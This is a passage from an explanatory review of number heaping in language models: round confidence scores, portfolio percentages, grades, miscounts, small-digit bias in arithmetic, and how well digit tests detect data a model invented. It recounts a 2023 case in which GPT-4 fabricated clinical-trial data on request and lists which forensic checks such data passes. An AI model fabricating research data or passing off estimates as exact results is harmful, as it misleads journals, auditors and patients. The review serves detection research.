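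| Model | Most common value | Top three values | Distinct values | 0–100 | 0–73 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85.3% | 21 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92.1% | 17 | 96.5% | 82.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78.2% | 28 | 88.7% | 71.2% | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 81.5% | 24 | 90.1% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 88.6% | 19 | 92.1% | 78.4% | 62.5% |
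| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90.3% | 15 | 95.3% | 82.6% | 68.4% |

On the standard scale, three values made up 78.2 to 92.1 percent of each model's answers, and the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers. Dai and Wang also calculated the entropy of the answers, which measures the average information in an answer. It ranged from 0.95 bits for Gemini, about the same as an even choice between two options, to 1.88 bits for Llama 4 Maverick, slightly less than an even choice among four. Using all 101 numbers equally often would give 6.66 bits.

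Whipple's index for these answers would be about 440 to 480, well above the roughly 300 found in Indian censuses. But the usual one-fifth baseline is doubtful here, because a model that is certain of many answers should often output 100, which is a multiple of 5.

The irregular scales help with this problem because their maximums are not round. Dai and Wang used three of similar width (0 to 73, 14 to 86 and 7 to 79), and about a fifth of the numbers on each are multiples of 5. The share of round answers fell from 89–97 percent on the standard scale to 69–83 percent on these three. On the narrow scale from 3 to 38, it was still 58–68 percent, although some models gave answers clearly outside that scale, up to 21 percent of the time.

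Results on a scale from 0 to 97 give the best evidence that the models favor round numbers because they are round. On the standard scale, 68 percent of Gemini's answers were 100. If those answers had meant absolute certainty, they should have changed to 97 when 97 became the maximum. But 93.8 percent of its answers on the new scale were multiples of 5, so at most 6.2 percent could have been 97.

### Where the preference comes from

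Dai and Wang examined the token probabilities of two of the open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, just before each model wrote its confidence. On the 0 to 100 scale, multiples of 5 had 92.4 and 94.1 percent, respectively, of the probability among the most likely tokens. On a scale from 0 to 20, they had 67.3 and 69.8 percent, still nearly three times the share they would get if all 21 numbers were equally likely.

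Dai and Wang think that models favour these numbers because they are common in training text, not because the models deliberately assess themselves. But they didn't measure how often the numbers occur in any training text. The token probabilities closely matched the models' answers, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.93, which is unsurprising because a model picks its answers from those probabilities. The match shows that the preference exists before the model selects a token, but not where it came from.

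A number's overall frequency can't fully explain why models favour it, because similar models avoid multiples of 5 when they pick random numbers. Woodin and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, being a multiple of 5 adds almost nothing to a number's frequency in British English, yet GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B both chose 95 most often. Models more likely learn which numbers suit which context. People may well write "95 percent" far more often than "94 percent" when they describe how sure they are, even if the two numbers are about equally common elsewhere.

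### Investment portfolios

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four OpenAI models act as financial advisers to 1,000 fictional clients. Each client had an age, an income, savings, debts, a stated tolerance for risk and several other characteristics. The models chose from 20 products, such as savings accounts and index funds, and assigned each chosen product a percentage of the portfolio. The percentages had to add up to 100, but the models were not asked to use round numbers.

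Between 89 and 100 percent of the allocations were multiples of 5, depending on the model. The round-number excess, *b*, was therefore between 0.87 and 1.00, where 1 means that every value is a multiple of 5. GPT-4o had the highest excess, with only multiples of 5.

The percentages in a portfolio depend on one another because they must sum to 100. Suppose a model gives five products 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. If it lowers the first to 28, it has to raise another, perhaps from 25 to 27, so a portfolio can never contain just one percentage that isn't a multiple of 5. A significance test that treats each percentage as a separate observation will overstate the evidence. It would be safer to count how many whole portfolios contain only multiples of 5.

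The clients are not fully independent observations either. Ross and Lo found that the models based their advice largely on the client's stated risk tolerance, which had only four levels, so many clients probably received similar portfolios. A model can also produce round values without rounding, because splitting a portfolio equally among 4, 5, 10 or 20 products gives only multiples of 5%. These problems make the size of *b* less certain, but they could hardly explain values so close to 1.

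Ross and Lo then repeated the experiment with web search. When search was merely available or encouraged, the model used it for fewer than 1 percent of clients, so they required the models to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions before giving advice. For the three GPT-5.4 models, the share of multiples of 5 fell to between 63 and 69 percent, and *b* to between 0.54 and 0.61. For GPT-4o, *b* fell only from 1.00 to 0.95.

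Why search had this effect is unclear. The portfolios also became more diversified, but that doesn't seem to explain the change. Smaller holdings might call for finer percentages, such as 3 or 8, yet GPT-4o's portfolios diversified the most and stayed almost entirely round. The retrieved pages may have contained many precise figures, making such figures more likely in the reply. The less round allocations were not necessarily calculated, since current interest rates, for example, don't imply that a client should hold 13 percent in bonds instead of 15.

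### Grades

Researchers had noticed heaping in models' grades by 2024. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100. They gave 90 and 95 far more often than scores such as 92, and rarely gave scores below 60. In *CBEval* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024), a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. It gave multiples of 5 disproportionately often, and its most common grade was 65.

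Newer models still give certain scores disproportionately often. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same 2,284 answers on several scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave 78.9 percent of them the maximum. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5 percent. A 7.0 on that scale is equivalent to 80 out of 100, so many answers that received full marks on the first scale scored lower on the second.

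For maths problems, the model seems to have used 7.0 to mean full marks. Kim and colleagues converted the scores to a 100-point scale and compared each one with the score the same answer had received on the 0 to 5 scale. At first, 64.8 percent of the maths scores differed by more than 10 points. When the prompt told the model to give a fully correct answer the maximum, only 3.2 percent did. The same instruction helped much less with replies to open-ended requests, where the share fell from 97.1 to 71.6 percent. The most common score was also not always a round number, since on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7 it was 4.6.

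Other models show a similar pattern on small scales. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that when models scored texts for qualities such as political leaning, their scores clustered at whole numbers and at the midpoint of the scale.

Scores can also bunch for reasons unrelated to a preference for certain numbers. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), Google's Gemma scored 12,100 English-test essays from 0 to 5, and 78.6 percent of its scores were between 2.5 and 4.0. But many of the essays were average. The testing organisation had placed 54.3 percent of them in its middle band, compared with 60.1 percent for Gemma. Marking schemes can also cause bunching. The British universities in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) use a 0 to 100 scale but allow only 17 or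 32 particular marks, so a heaping test there would mostly detect the marking rules.

In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five small open-weight models for random numbers within the scoring range, to separate a preference for certain numbers from a judgement of the text. When each model then scored texts, they lowered the probability of the numbers it had picked more often and raised the probability of those it had picked less often. The scores' average rank correlation with human scores rose in all four tasks, including from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries. If the original scores had reflected only the texts, the correction should have made them worse.

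In three of the tasks, the correction raised this correlation more when models were asked for a random number after the instructions for the scoring task, which again suggests that favourite numbers depend on context. But the improvement was uneven. In a task that involved comparing the meaning of two sentences, the average correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.72, but most of that increase came from a single model that had been close to useless before the correction.

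### Can a heaped number still be informative?

A model whose stated confidence is always 90 or 95 may still give 95 more often when its answer is right. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness, and 1 if every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

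Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. It states a confidence of 95 for 70 of the right answers and 90 for the other 30. For the wrong answers, it states 95 for 30 and 90 for 70. If we pair every right answer with every wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in 49 percent of pairs, and the two are tied in 42 percent. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. Every stated value is a multiple of 5, so *b* is 1, yet the values carry information about which answers are right.

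Dai and Wang report AUROCs from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2, but their figures for Gemini are inconsistent. The answers to which Gemini gave 100 were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for its answers overall. Right and wrong answers must therefore have received 100 about equally often, which produces many ties. Even if Gemini had ranked all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC could not be much above 0.6, but the reported value is 0.79. The value for Qwen3-30B also looks too high, by a smaller margin.

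Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found much weaker separation. Four models answered harder multiple-choice questions, and the AUROC of their numerical confidence was between 0.51 and 0.68. The probabilities the models gave to the options they chose had higher AUROCs, from 0.62 to 0.80. On one of the two tests, Gemma 4 reported a confidence of 100 more than 98 percent of the time, so its stated confidence carried almost no information.

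Later in the experiment, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence usually predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 across the combinations of model and test where numerical confidence was usable. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. On that view, a stated confidence of 95 is informative, but much of the information is about whether the model will keep its answer.

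*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how this confidence forms inside a model, mainly Gemma 3 27B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. A confidence signal appeared at the line break just after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. When the researchers copied the internal activity at that point from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised it. The signal also contained information that the token probabilities of the answer did not.

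This is evidence against the idea that models choose a confidence rating only because it sounds right. Most of these experiments used verbal categories such as "almost certain" instead of numbers, so they don't show how a model turns its internal signal into a number like 95. The signal may be fairly fine-grained, and the model may round it when it writes the answer.

If so, a different scale might preserve more of the signal, and Dai and Wang found some evidence of this. They estimated how much of a model's available information was conveyed by its stated confidence, where 1 means all of it. The 0 to 20 scale did better than the 0 to 100 scale for every model, but the gains were small. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. But no single scale suits every task. For grading, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed best with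 people on a 0 to 5 scale and worst on a 0 to 10 scale.

Heaped portfolio allocations can be informative too. All of GPT-4o's allocations were multiples of 5 when it worked without web search, yet a statistical model based on the client's profile explained 88 percent of the variation in the percentage allocated to shares. Most of that explained variation came from the client's stated risk tolerance, so the allocations carried little information about the client's other circumstances.

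For both confidence and grades, the ranking of a model's numbers is more trustworthy than their level. When GPT-5.2 gave 95 percent confidence, it was right only 85 percent of the time. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 models as essay graders and found that their scores correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). But on a Brazilian exam marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. Sunkavalli found that comparing a model's grades with human grades on 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the correctable error. This can correct a model that is consistently too harsh, but it can't recover differences between essays that the model gave the same round score.

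## Do favoured digits appear when a model must count or calculate?

A count has an exact right answer, unlike a confidence score or a grade, so researchers who know the true numbers can tell whether a heap on 50 comes from the material or from the model. Nobody seems to have applied Whipple's index, or any other demographic heaping index, to a model's counts. But a few studies report how often models gave each answer, and their figures show that models give some answers unusually often even when they are supposed to count. Only some of these answers are round (here, multiples of 5).

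### Counting objects in videos

*CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on counting coloured cubes or spheres in 2,600 short computer-generated videos. The objects stayed still while the camera turned, and each model received ten frames per video. The true count took 26 values between 5 and 50, with exactly 100 videos for each, so a model that gave some number far more than 100 times favoured it. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right in only 27.6 percent of videos. Twenty people who looked at the same frames from 104 of the videos averaged 90.8 percent, so the task was feasible.

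LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open-weight model, came close to Gemini with 26.8 percent. It used only 16 different numbers, and five of them made up 80 percent of its answers.

| Answer | Times given | Times right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 716 | 95 | 13% |
| 30 | 628 | 43 | 7% |
| 50 | 373 | 94 | 25% |
| 12 | 224 | 87 | 39% |
| 10 | 124 | 49 | 40% |

The model answered 20 for 95 of the 100 videos that showed exactly 20 objects, but also for 621 videos that showed some other number. Accuracy at a favourite number is weak evidence of counting ability, because a model that always answered 20 would be right on every video with 20 objects. The model never answered 40, so it got all 100 videos with 40 objects wrong.

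A rough calculation from these figures puts the model's Whipple's index at 358 or more, because the answers 10, 20, 30 and 50 alone make up 72 percent of the roughly 2,570 numbers it gave. Perfect counting would have given 115 rather than 100, because 6 of the 26 true counts are multiples of 5. Using that true share instead of one-fifth in the formula for the round-number excess gives a *b* of at least 0.63. The heaping is heavier than in the Indian censuses. Ansari found the opposite pattern in random numbers, with tuned models almost never choosing a multiple of 10.

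GPT-5.4's estimates were far more accurate, off by an average of 1.7 objects, and it used 48 different numbers. It still favoured some numbers, most prominently 39, which it gave at least 126 more times than any of the four nearest numbers. It gave 30 at least 114 fewer times than a close neighbour on either side. Gemini 3.1 Pro's most prominent favourite was 36, which was never the right answer. A heaping index would easily detect LLaVA-Video's preference for certain numbers, but it could miss GPT-5.4's or even register it as a lack of rounding.

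Chapus and colleagues tried three wordings of the question on three of the models, and the uneven pattern of favourites remained.

### Is the right count somewhere inside the model?

A model might favour certain answers because it has no better information. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) tested this with videos in which an action repeats between 1 and 20 times. Some showed people exercising, and others were simple animations, such as a flashing disc. On exercise videos with 14 to 20 repetitions, the best of seven general-purpose models came within one of the true count 22.2 percent of the time, compared with 65.6 percent for a program built to count repetitions.

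They then trained a simple statistical readout on the internal activity of two of the models, taken from just before each wrote its answer. On the animations, the readout came within one of the true count more than 91 percent of the time, compared with 16 to 18 percent for the models' own answers. On a balanced set of exercise videos, the readout for Cosmos-Reason2-8B was off by an average of 2.5 repetitions, while the model's answers were off by 3.9.

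Some of this gap may come from the readout's training on 1,000 labelled clips, from which it learned that the answer was always between 1 and 20. The models weren't given this range. But knowing the range can't explain the whole gap, because a readout trained on shuffled labels had the same information and was off by an average of 6.6. Ait Hou and colleagues found a similar gap for lists of words.

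A number's frequency in text seems to partly explain which numbers models write instead. Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared the probabilities of the words "one" to "twenty", each a single token. By this measure, Qwen3-VL-8B settled on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 on "eighteen". Each number's frequency in the answers correlated at 0.41 with its frequency in text, which accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation.

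*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reported a related effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. The models counted lists of 1 to 100 words or characters, with 30 lists of each length, and were more accurate when the right answer was a number that is common on the internet. The experiments with videos suggest one reason, which is that a model that falls back on common numbers will be right more often when the true count is one of them, even if it is no better at counting those lists.

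### Short lists and even numbers

In the first trials by Ríos-García and colleagues, wrong counts clustered on multiples of 10. The pattern is different for lists of 3 to 15 items, where only three possible counts (5, 10 and 15) are multiples of 5. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 lists and recorded their most common wrong answers. The table shows the results for lists of everyday English words.

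| Model | Accuracy | Most common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 13, 14, 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 12, 14, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 12, 13, 8 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 45% | 12, 6, 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 11, 10, 12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 10, 11, 12 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 11, 8, 9 |

Only 3 of these 21 entries are multiples of 5. Several models instead tended to replace an odd count with a nearby even one. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of 10 everyday words, but only 5 percent of lists of 11. Llama and OLMo mostly undercounted.

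This habit was present before instruction tuning, which strengthened it. The numbers 8, 12 and 14 made up 45 percent of wrong answers in the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B and 72 percent in the tuned version. The frequency of numbers in training text explained this habit poorly. OLMo was generally more accurate when the correct count was a number that appeared often in a sample of 50,000 documents from its training data, but this relationship disappeared for lists of eight or more items.

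The errors nearly vanished when Ait Hou and colleagues told the models to write out the items before giving the total. Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B then reached 97 to 100 percent accuracy. Repeated use of the same wrong numbers is therefore a sign that a model answered without a written count, at least for short lists of distinct items. This sign is hard to use without knowing the true counts, because an answer of 12 could be right or wrong.

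### Long strings and round totals

Dai and Fan made counting harder by using identical items, such as a long string of "a"s separated by commas. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627. A model's accuracy usually collapsed quickly beyond its capacity.

The wrong answers fell into two groups. In some, the model was off by a fixed amount, usually 1 to 5 items but sometimes close to 50 or 100. In others, it gave a favourite number whatever the true count was. Answers that were wrong by more than 10 items gathered in bands at round values. This is the clearest evidence across many models that counts heap on round numbers, but it applies only when a model miscounts. A heaping test on counts of short strings would find little heaping, because most of those counts are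 correct.

Writing out the count does not reliably prevent round answers when the items are identical. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens, yet the median change in counting capacity was zero. A model can write "1, 2, 3", but nothing in a string of identical letters shows which letter each number belongs to, so the model can end up counting its own list instead of the string.

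Of the 697 written attempts that ended in a wrong answer, 125 were of this kind and stopped at a round total. Another 96 continued past the true end, including one that reached 1,000 before the model wrote that it still had to count the actual string. In these attempts the model did count, but it counted the wrong thing, so a check that looked only for a numbered count in the reply would accept the totals.

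### Wrong by exactly a hundred

Rounding should affect the last digits of a count first, but Gemini 3.7 Flash often got the last digits right and the hundreds digit wrong. Of its 47 wrong answers beyond its capacity, 32 were exactly 100 too low, as when a string of 297 letters is counted as 197. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit of the count, the model was right in 233 of 240 trials, at lengths up to 479.

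To test whether the model was slipping when it wrote the final number, they asked for the answer in words and then as separate digits. Errors of exactly 100 remained common, making up 31 of 62 wrong answers in words and 42 of 58 in separate digits. The model reasons before it answers, so it could still have dropped the hundred in its reasoning text.

Heaping indices and last-digit tests cannot detect an answer that is 100 too low, because subtracting 100 leaves the last digit unchanged. Levy and Geva (2025) report that models' numerical errors are often scattered across the digits of an answer instead of lying close to its true value. A wrong answer can therefore be far off and still have a plausible last digit, or be wrong only in its last digit.

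### Small digits in calculations

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, looked for favoured digits in arithmetic. They examined a 22.4-terabyte collection of text used to train the OLMo 2 models and found that its digit frequencies closely followed Benford's law, which favours small digits. They suspected that models learn this preference and apply it to problems where it leads to errors.

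To test this, they assembled seven kinds of problem, with more than 1,000 examples of each:

- addition and subtraction
- multiplication
- division
- evaluating a formula
- finding a root to the nearest whole number
- solving a simple equation
- continuing a sequence

The problems were chosen so that each digit from 0 to 9 made up 10 percent of the digits in the correct answers. Any surplus of a digit in the replies therefore had to come from the model.

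Shao and colleagues tested six open-weight models, and all of them wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12 percent of the digits, while 8 and 9 were much too rare. For each wrong answer, the researchers noted the first digit that differed from the correct answer. If a model writes 5,241 when the answer is 5,240, for example, that digit is the final 1. These first wrong digits were skewed towards small values even more strongly than the digits in the answers as a whole, and their distribution was close to Benford's law.

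The same preference appeared in a task that required almost no arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the last number in a list and double it. It was more accurate when the relevant digit was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9. In one case, the list ended in 1.81 and 8.26, and the model took 1.81 as the last number.

This preference is different from heaping, because 1 is not a round last digit. If the share of final 1s rose to 12 percent and the other nine digits stayed equally common, Whipple's index would be 98, which looks like honest data. A chi-square test on last digits could detect the surplus, but the average result would reach the 5 percent cut-off only with about 1,800 answers. A preference this mild therefore can't be used to judge a single reply.

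### Tracing the preference to neurons

Shao and colleagues next looked for the preference inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can translate the activity after each layer into a provisional ranking of possible next tokens. When the model was uncertain, small digits gained most of their advantage in the last few layers. This advantage came mainly from the feed-forward parts of those layers, which consist of many units called neurons.

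To measure how strongly a neuron promotes a digit, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by how much the neuron's output favours it. The score for digit *i* is

$$\text{DSC}_i = \frac{\sum_{j=0}^{9} \text{rank}(j)}{\text{rank}(i)}$$

If a neuron ranks the digit 1 in 10th place and each of the other nine digits in 1,000th place, its score is 901 for 1 and about 9 for each of the others. Summed over all neurons, the scores correlated at 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any two sets of figures that fall steadily from digit 1 to digit 9 will correlate strongly.

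Shao and colleagues then switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. This corrected some errors. In one equation, one of the models had reached 366*k* = 5,856 and then answered 161. With the neurons off, it gave the correct answer, 16.

Across all the problems, however, switching off these neurons spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected. The table shows the results for simple equations, with the share of spoiled answers calculated from the other two figures.

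| Model | Share of digit 1, before and after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.2% → 13.0% | 0.76% | 0.27% | +0.49 points |
| Mistral 7B | 14.5% → 10.9% | 1.94% | 1.75% | +0.19 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% → 14.1% | 5.05% | 4.37% | +0.68 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.0% → 11.0% | 2.14% | 1.85% | +0.29 points |

Shao and colleagues ran this test on four models and four kinds of problem. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 combinations, fell in 4 and stayed the same in 1, with changes between −1.42 and +1.34 points. The researchers regard the corrected answers as evidence that the preference for small digits causes some errors. It probably causes a few, but many of the corrections may have occurred because any small disturbance can change an uncertain answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In Gemma 2 9B,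 the share of 1s hardly changed, yet about 2 percent of the answers to equations became right and nearly as many became wrong. Switching off neurons that favour some other digit would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Shao and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the training text caused the preference, since that would require training models on different text. They also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and leave open whether larger ones behave the same way.

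### Estimates in place of exact products

A model can also produce a round result by estimating when it should calculate. Rounding both numbers in 1,980 × 2,050 to 2,000 gives 4,000,000, but the exact product is 4,059,000. The estimate is 1.5 percent too low, which is good enough for many purposes. It is misleading only if the model presents it as the exact product.

In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when models take shortcuts of this kind. They wrote 4,800 multiple-choice problems, some with a useful shortcut and some without. For example, 98 × 14 is easy to work out as 100 × 14 minus 2 × 14, but 73 × 14 has no similar shortcut. They tested five models, the largest of them older or fairly small, with either an ordinary request for step-by-step work or a prompt that encouraged intuition and easy calculation.

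With the ordinary prompt, the models used shortcuts on fewer than 40 percent of the four-digit problems that had one. Encouraging them to use shortcuts raised accuracy by up to 15 percent on those problems, but lowered it by up to 12 percent on problems without a shortcut, where the models estimated anyway. The models were also poor at recognising when a shortcut would help, and some said one would help on practically every problem.

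This shows that a prompt can make a model estimate instead of calculate, even when an estimate is not good enough, but not how often models do so without such a prompt. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the study also can't show whether the models would have written round numbers of their own.

### Why invented numbers can pass a Benford test

As the invented town populations suggested, a model may match Benford's law simply because small leading digits are common in its training text. The same could happen in business accounts, where auditors rely on the Benford test.

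If the true leading digits of 1,000 invoice totals follow Benford's law, about 30.1 percent of the totals will begin with 1. A model could calculate 800 of them correctly and invent the other 200, and that share would stay about the same as long as the invented totals also followed the law. The same would be true if the model invented all 1,000.

The same 200 invented totals would stand out if the true leading digits were evenly spread. Each digit should then begin 11.1 percent of the totals, but the invented ones would raise the share for 1 to 14.9 percent. Chi-square would average about 28, well above the cut-off of 15.5. Shao and colleagues could detect the preference for small digits because they had balanced the correct answers in this way, which an auditor with a set of real invoices can't do.

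Their experiments concern wrong digits in arithmetic, and they did not ask models to invent realistic data. A model could favour small digits when it miscalculates but make up a table with too many 7s. Even so, a good match with Benford's law is not evidence that a model calculated its figures.

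## Can digit tests expose data that a model invented?

In November 2023, the eye specialists Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported that they had asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to invent patient data for a clinical trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. They had specified which operation should do better. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), the data set covered 160 men and 140 women and favoured one operation. A real trial with 77 patients in 2010 had found that the two gave similar results for up to two years. GPT-4 invented the figures because it was asked to, so they are not rhetorically chosen numbers. But someone could submit such a data set to a journal as real, and the editors might have little besides the numbers to judge it by.

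### What analysts found in the 2023 data

The biostatistician Wilkinson and a colleague, Lu, examined the data at the request of the journal *Nature*. Too many patients had ages ending in 7 or 8, and some had names that did not match their sex. Patients' eyesight before surgery had no relation to their eyesight afterwards.

Whipple's index would not have detected the problem with the ages. Suppose that 7 and 8 each made up 16 percent of the last digits and the other eight digits 8.5 percent each. The index would be 85, which suggests slightly too few round numbers (here, multiples of 5). Chi-square for 300 such ages would be 27, well above the cut-off of 16.9, so a test of all ten digits would detect the problem.

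Wjst obtained the same file and, in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, listed seven flaws. Only one came from a digit test, which found that the second and third digits of two variables were unevenly distributed. Wjst tested for an even spread because Benford's law does not apply to this kind of data. But second digits can be uneven in a genuine trial too. If a measurement ranges from 43.0 to 47.9, its second digit can only be 3 to 7, so the third digit gives a safer test.

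The other flaws were visible without digit statistics. The file had no missing values, which is very unusual for a clinical trial, and it contained duplicate entries for some patients. Names and sexes did not match. Some operations were dated to weekends, when surgeons rarely schedule elective surgery. One measure of eyesight had only five values. Many patients were exactly 17 years old, which may explain part of the surplus of ages ending in 7, but not the surplus ending in 8.

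The analysts disagreed about the missing link between eyesight before and after surgery. Wilkinson and Lu counted it as a flaw, but Wjst did not expect a strong link in real patients. An analyst can test last digits with little medical knowledge, but needs more to judge whether two variables should be related.

Wilkinson had also begun asking people for other data sets made with GPT, and said in Hanson's *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge* that all of them so far would fail "even modest scrutiny". Taloni pointed out in the same article that the eye-surgery data came from a single simple prompt, and that a determined fabricator would correct the faults.

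### The 2025 follow-up

Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, tested how far such corrections could go. Wjst was now one of the authors. GPT-4o produced 12 data sets for three fictional studies of eye diseases, and the team ran 304 forensic tests on them. These found 103 signs of fabrication (33.9 percent), including the following:

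| Sign of fabrication | Number found |
|---|---|
| Names that did not match the patient's gender | 12 |
| First visits at weekends | 12 |
| Very weak correlations between variables | 12 |
| Wrongly calculated ages | 9 |
| Repeated patterns in last digits | 7 |
| Suspicious distribution shapes | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

Only 7 of the 103 signs were in the last digits, so at least 5 of the 12 data sets had none there. An analyst who checked only last digits would have accepted those data sets.

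In a revised set of 12 data sets, the same examination found only 14 signs of fabrication in 304 tests (4.6 percent). Four of the data sets passed as authentic, while the others still had suspicious distribution shapes or other problems. If all 304 had been significance tests at the usual 5 percent level, genuine data would have failed about 15 of them by chance. Some of the checks were not significance tests, since a wrongly calculated age is an error rather than a chance result, but a 4.6 percent rate is still weak evidence of fabrication.

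### Numbers written by a model and numbers drawn by its code

The version of GPT-4 that made the 2023 data could write and run programs. This matters for digit tests because such a model can invent a column of data either by writing the values itself, token by token, or by writing a short program that draws them from a random number generator.

When models write random values themselves, the values often don't fit the requested distribution. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* tested 11 models by requesting 1,000 values from each of 15 standard distributions, such as the bell curve. When a model wrote all 1,000 values in one reply, the median model passed a statistical test of fit for 7 percent of the distributions, and the best passed for 40 percent. When each value came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models passed for none. The tests covered the whole distribution, so a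 failure doesn't necessarily mean that the last digits were uneven.

A random number generator doesn't favour particular digits, so a model's bias toward certain numbers can affect only the settings in the program, such as the average, the spread, the limits and the number of decimal places. A limit can produce a heap by itself. For instance, if a program replaces every age below 17 with 17, the file will contain an excess of 17-year-olds like the one Wjst found, though nobody has shown that a limit caused that one.

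Drawing each column separately would also explain many of the flaws unrelated to digits. A program that picks visit dates evenly from the calendar will put two-sevenths (29 percent) of them at weekends. If it picks names independently of the sex column, many of them will not match the listed sex. Two measurements drawn independently will have almost no correlation. Code therefore tends to remove the digit patterns but leave the relationships between columns wrong, which fits the follow-up's results.

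Code that generates data can also leave traces. Random number generators start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) notes that programmers commonly fix the seed, so a model has to choose a new one itself to get different results each time. The model could then use the numbers it picks most often as seeds, and a test of the data's last digits would not detect them. Copying real values can leave digit patterns too, as in the fake tumour samples that Bradshaw and Payne studied.

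Outsiders often can't tell how a model produced its numbers. In September 2026, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues gave three models summary statistics from 1,000 Japanese patients with hip fractures and asked each model to invent 1,000 more patients (*Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, 2026). They did not ask the models to use code, but could not rule out hidden computation.

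Averages can hint at how a model produced its data. If a program draws 1,000 values at random from a distribution with the requested average, their average will typically miss the target by about 0.025 standard deviations. Across nine variables, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed by 0.027, about as much as random draws would. GPT-5.6 Sol missed by 0.164. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed by only 0.001, which is too close for simple random draws and suggests that some process adjusted the values to fit. A last-digit test would not detect such a close match.

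### Comparing a table's wording with its digits

Fabricated research papers usually contain small tables of results rather than hundreds of patient records. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, built a detector for such papers. They collected 1,215 human-written papers on language technology and had models write 1,173 on similar topics (976 by GPT-4o and 197 by GPT-5.2). The models wrote complete articles from the abstracts of real papers and invented the experimental results.

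The invented tables were tidier than the real ones. The figures below are averages across tables.

| Measure | Human papers | GPT-4o papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of values equal to the table's most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Share of columns in strict rising or falling order | 19% | 42% |
| Decimal places | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| Share of rows where one value is the difference between two others | 50% | 24% |

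The last row may reflect how researchers report improvements. If one method scores 71.6 and another 76.3, a real table may also list the gain of 4.7. GPT-4o's tables may have listed fewer gains, so its lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that it subtracted wrongly.

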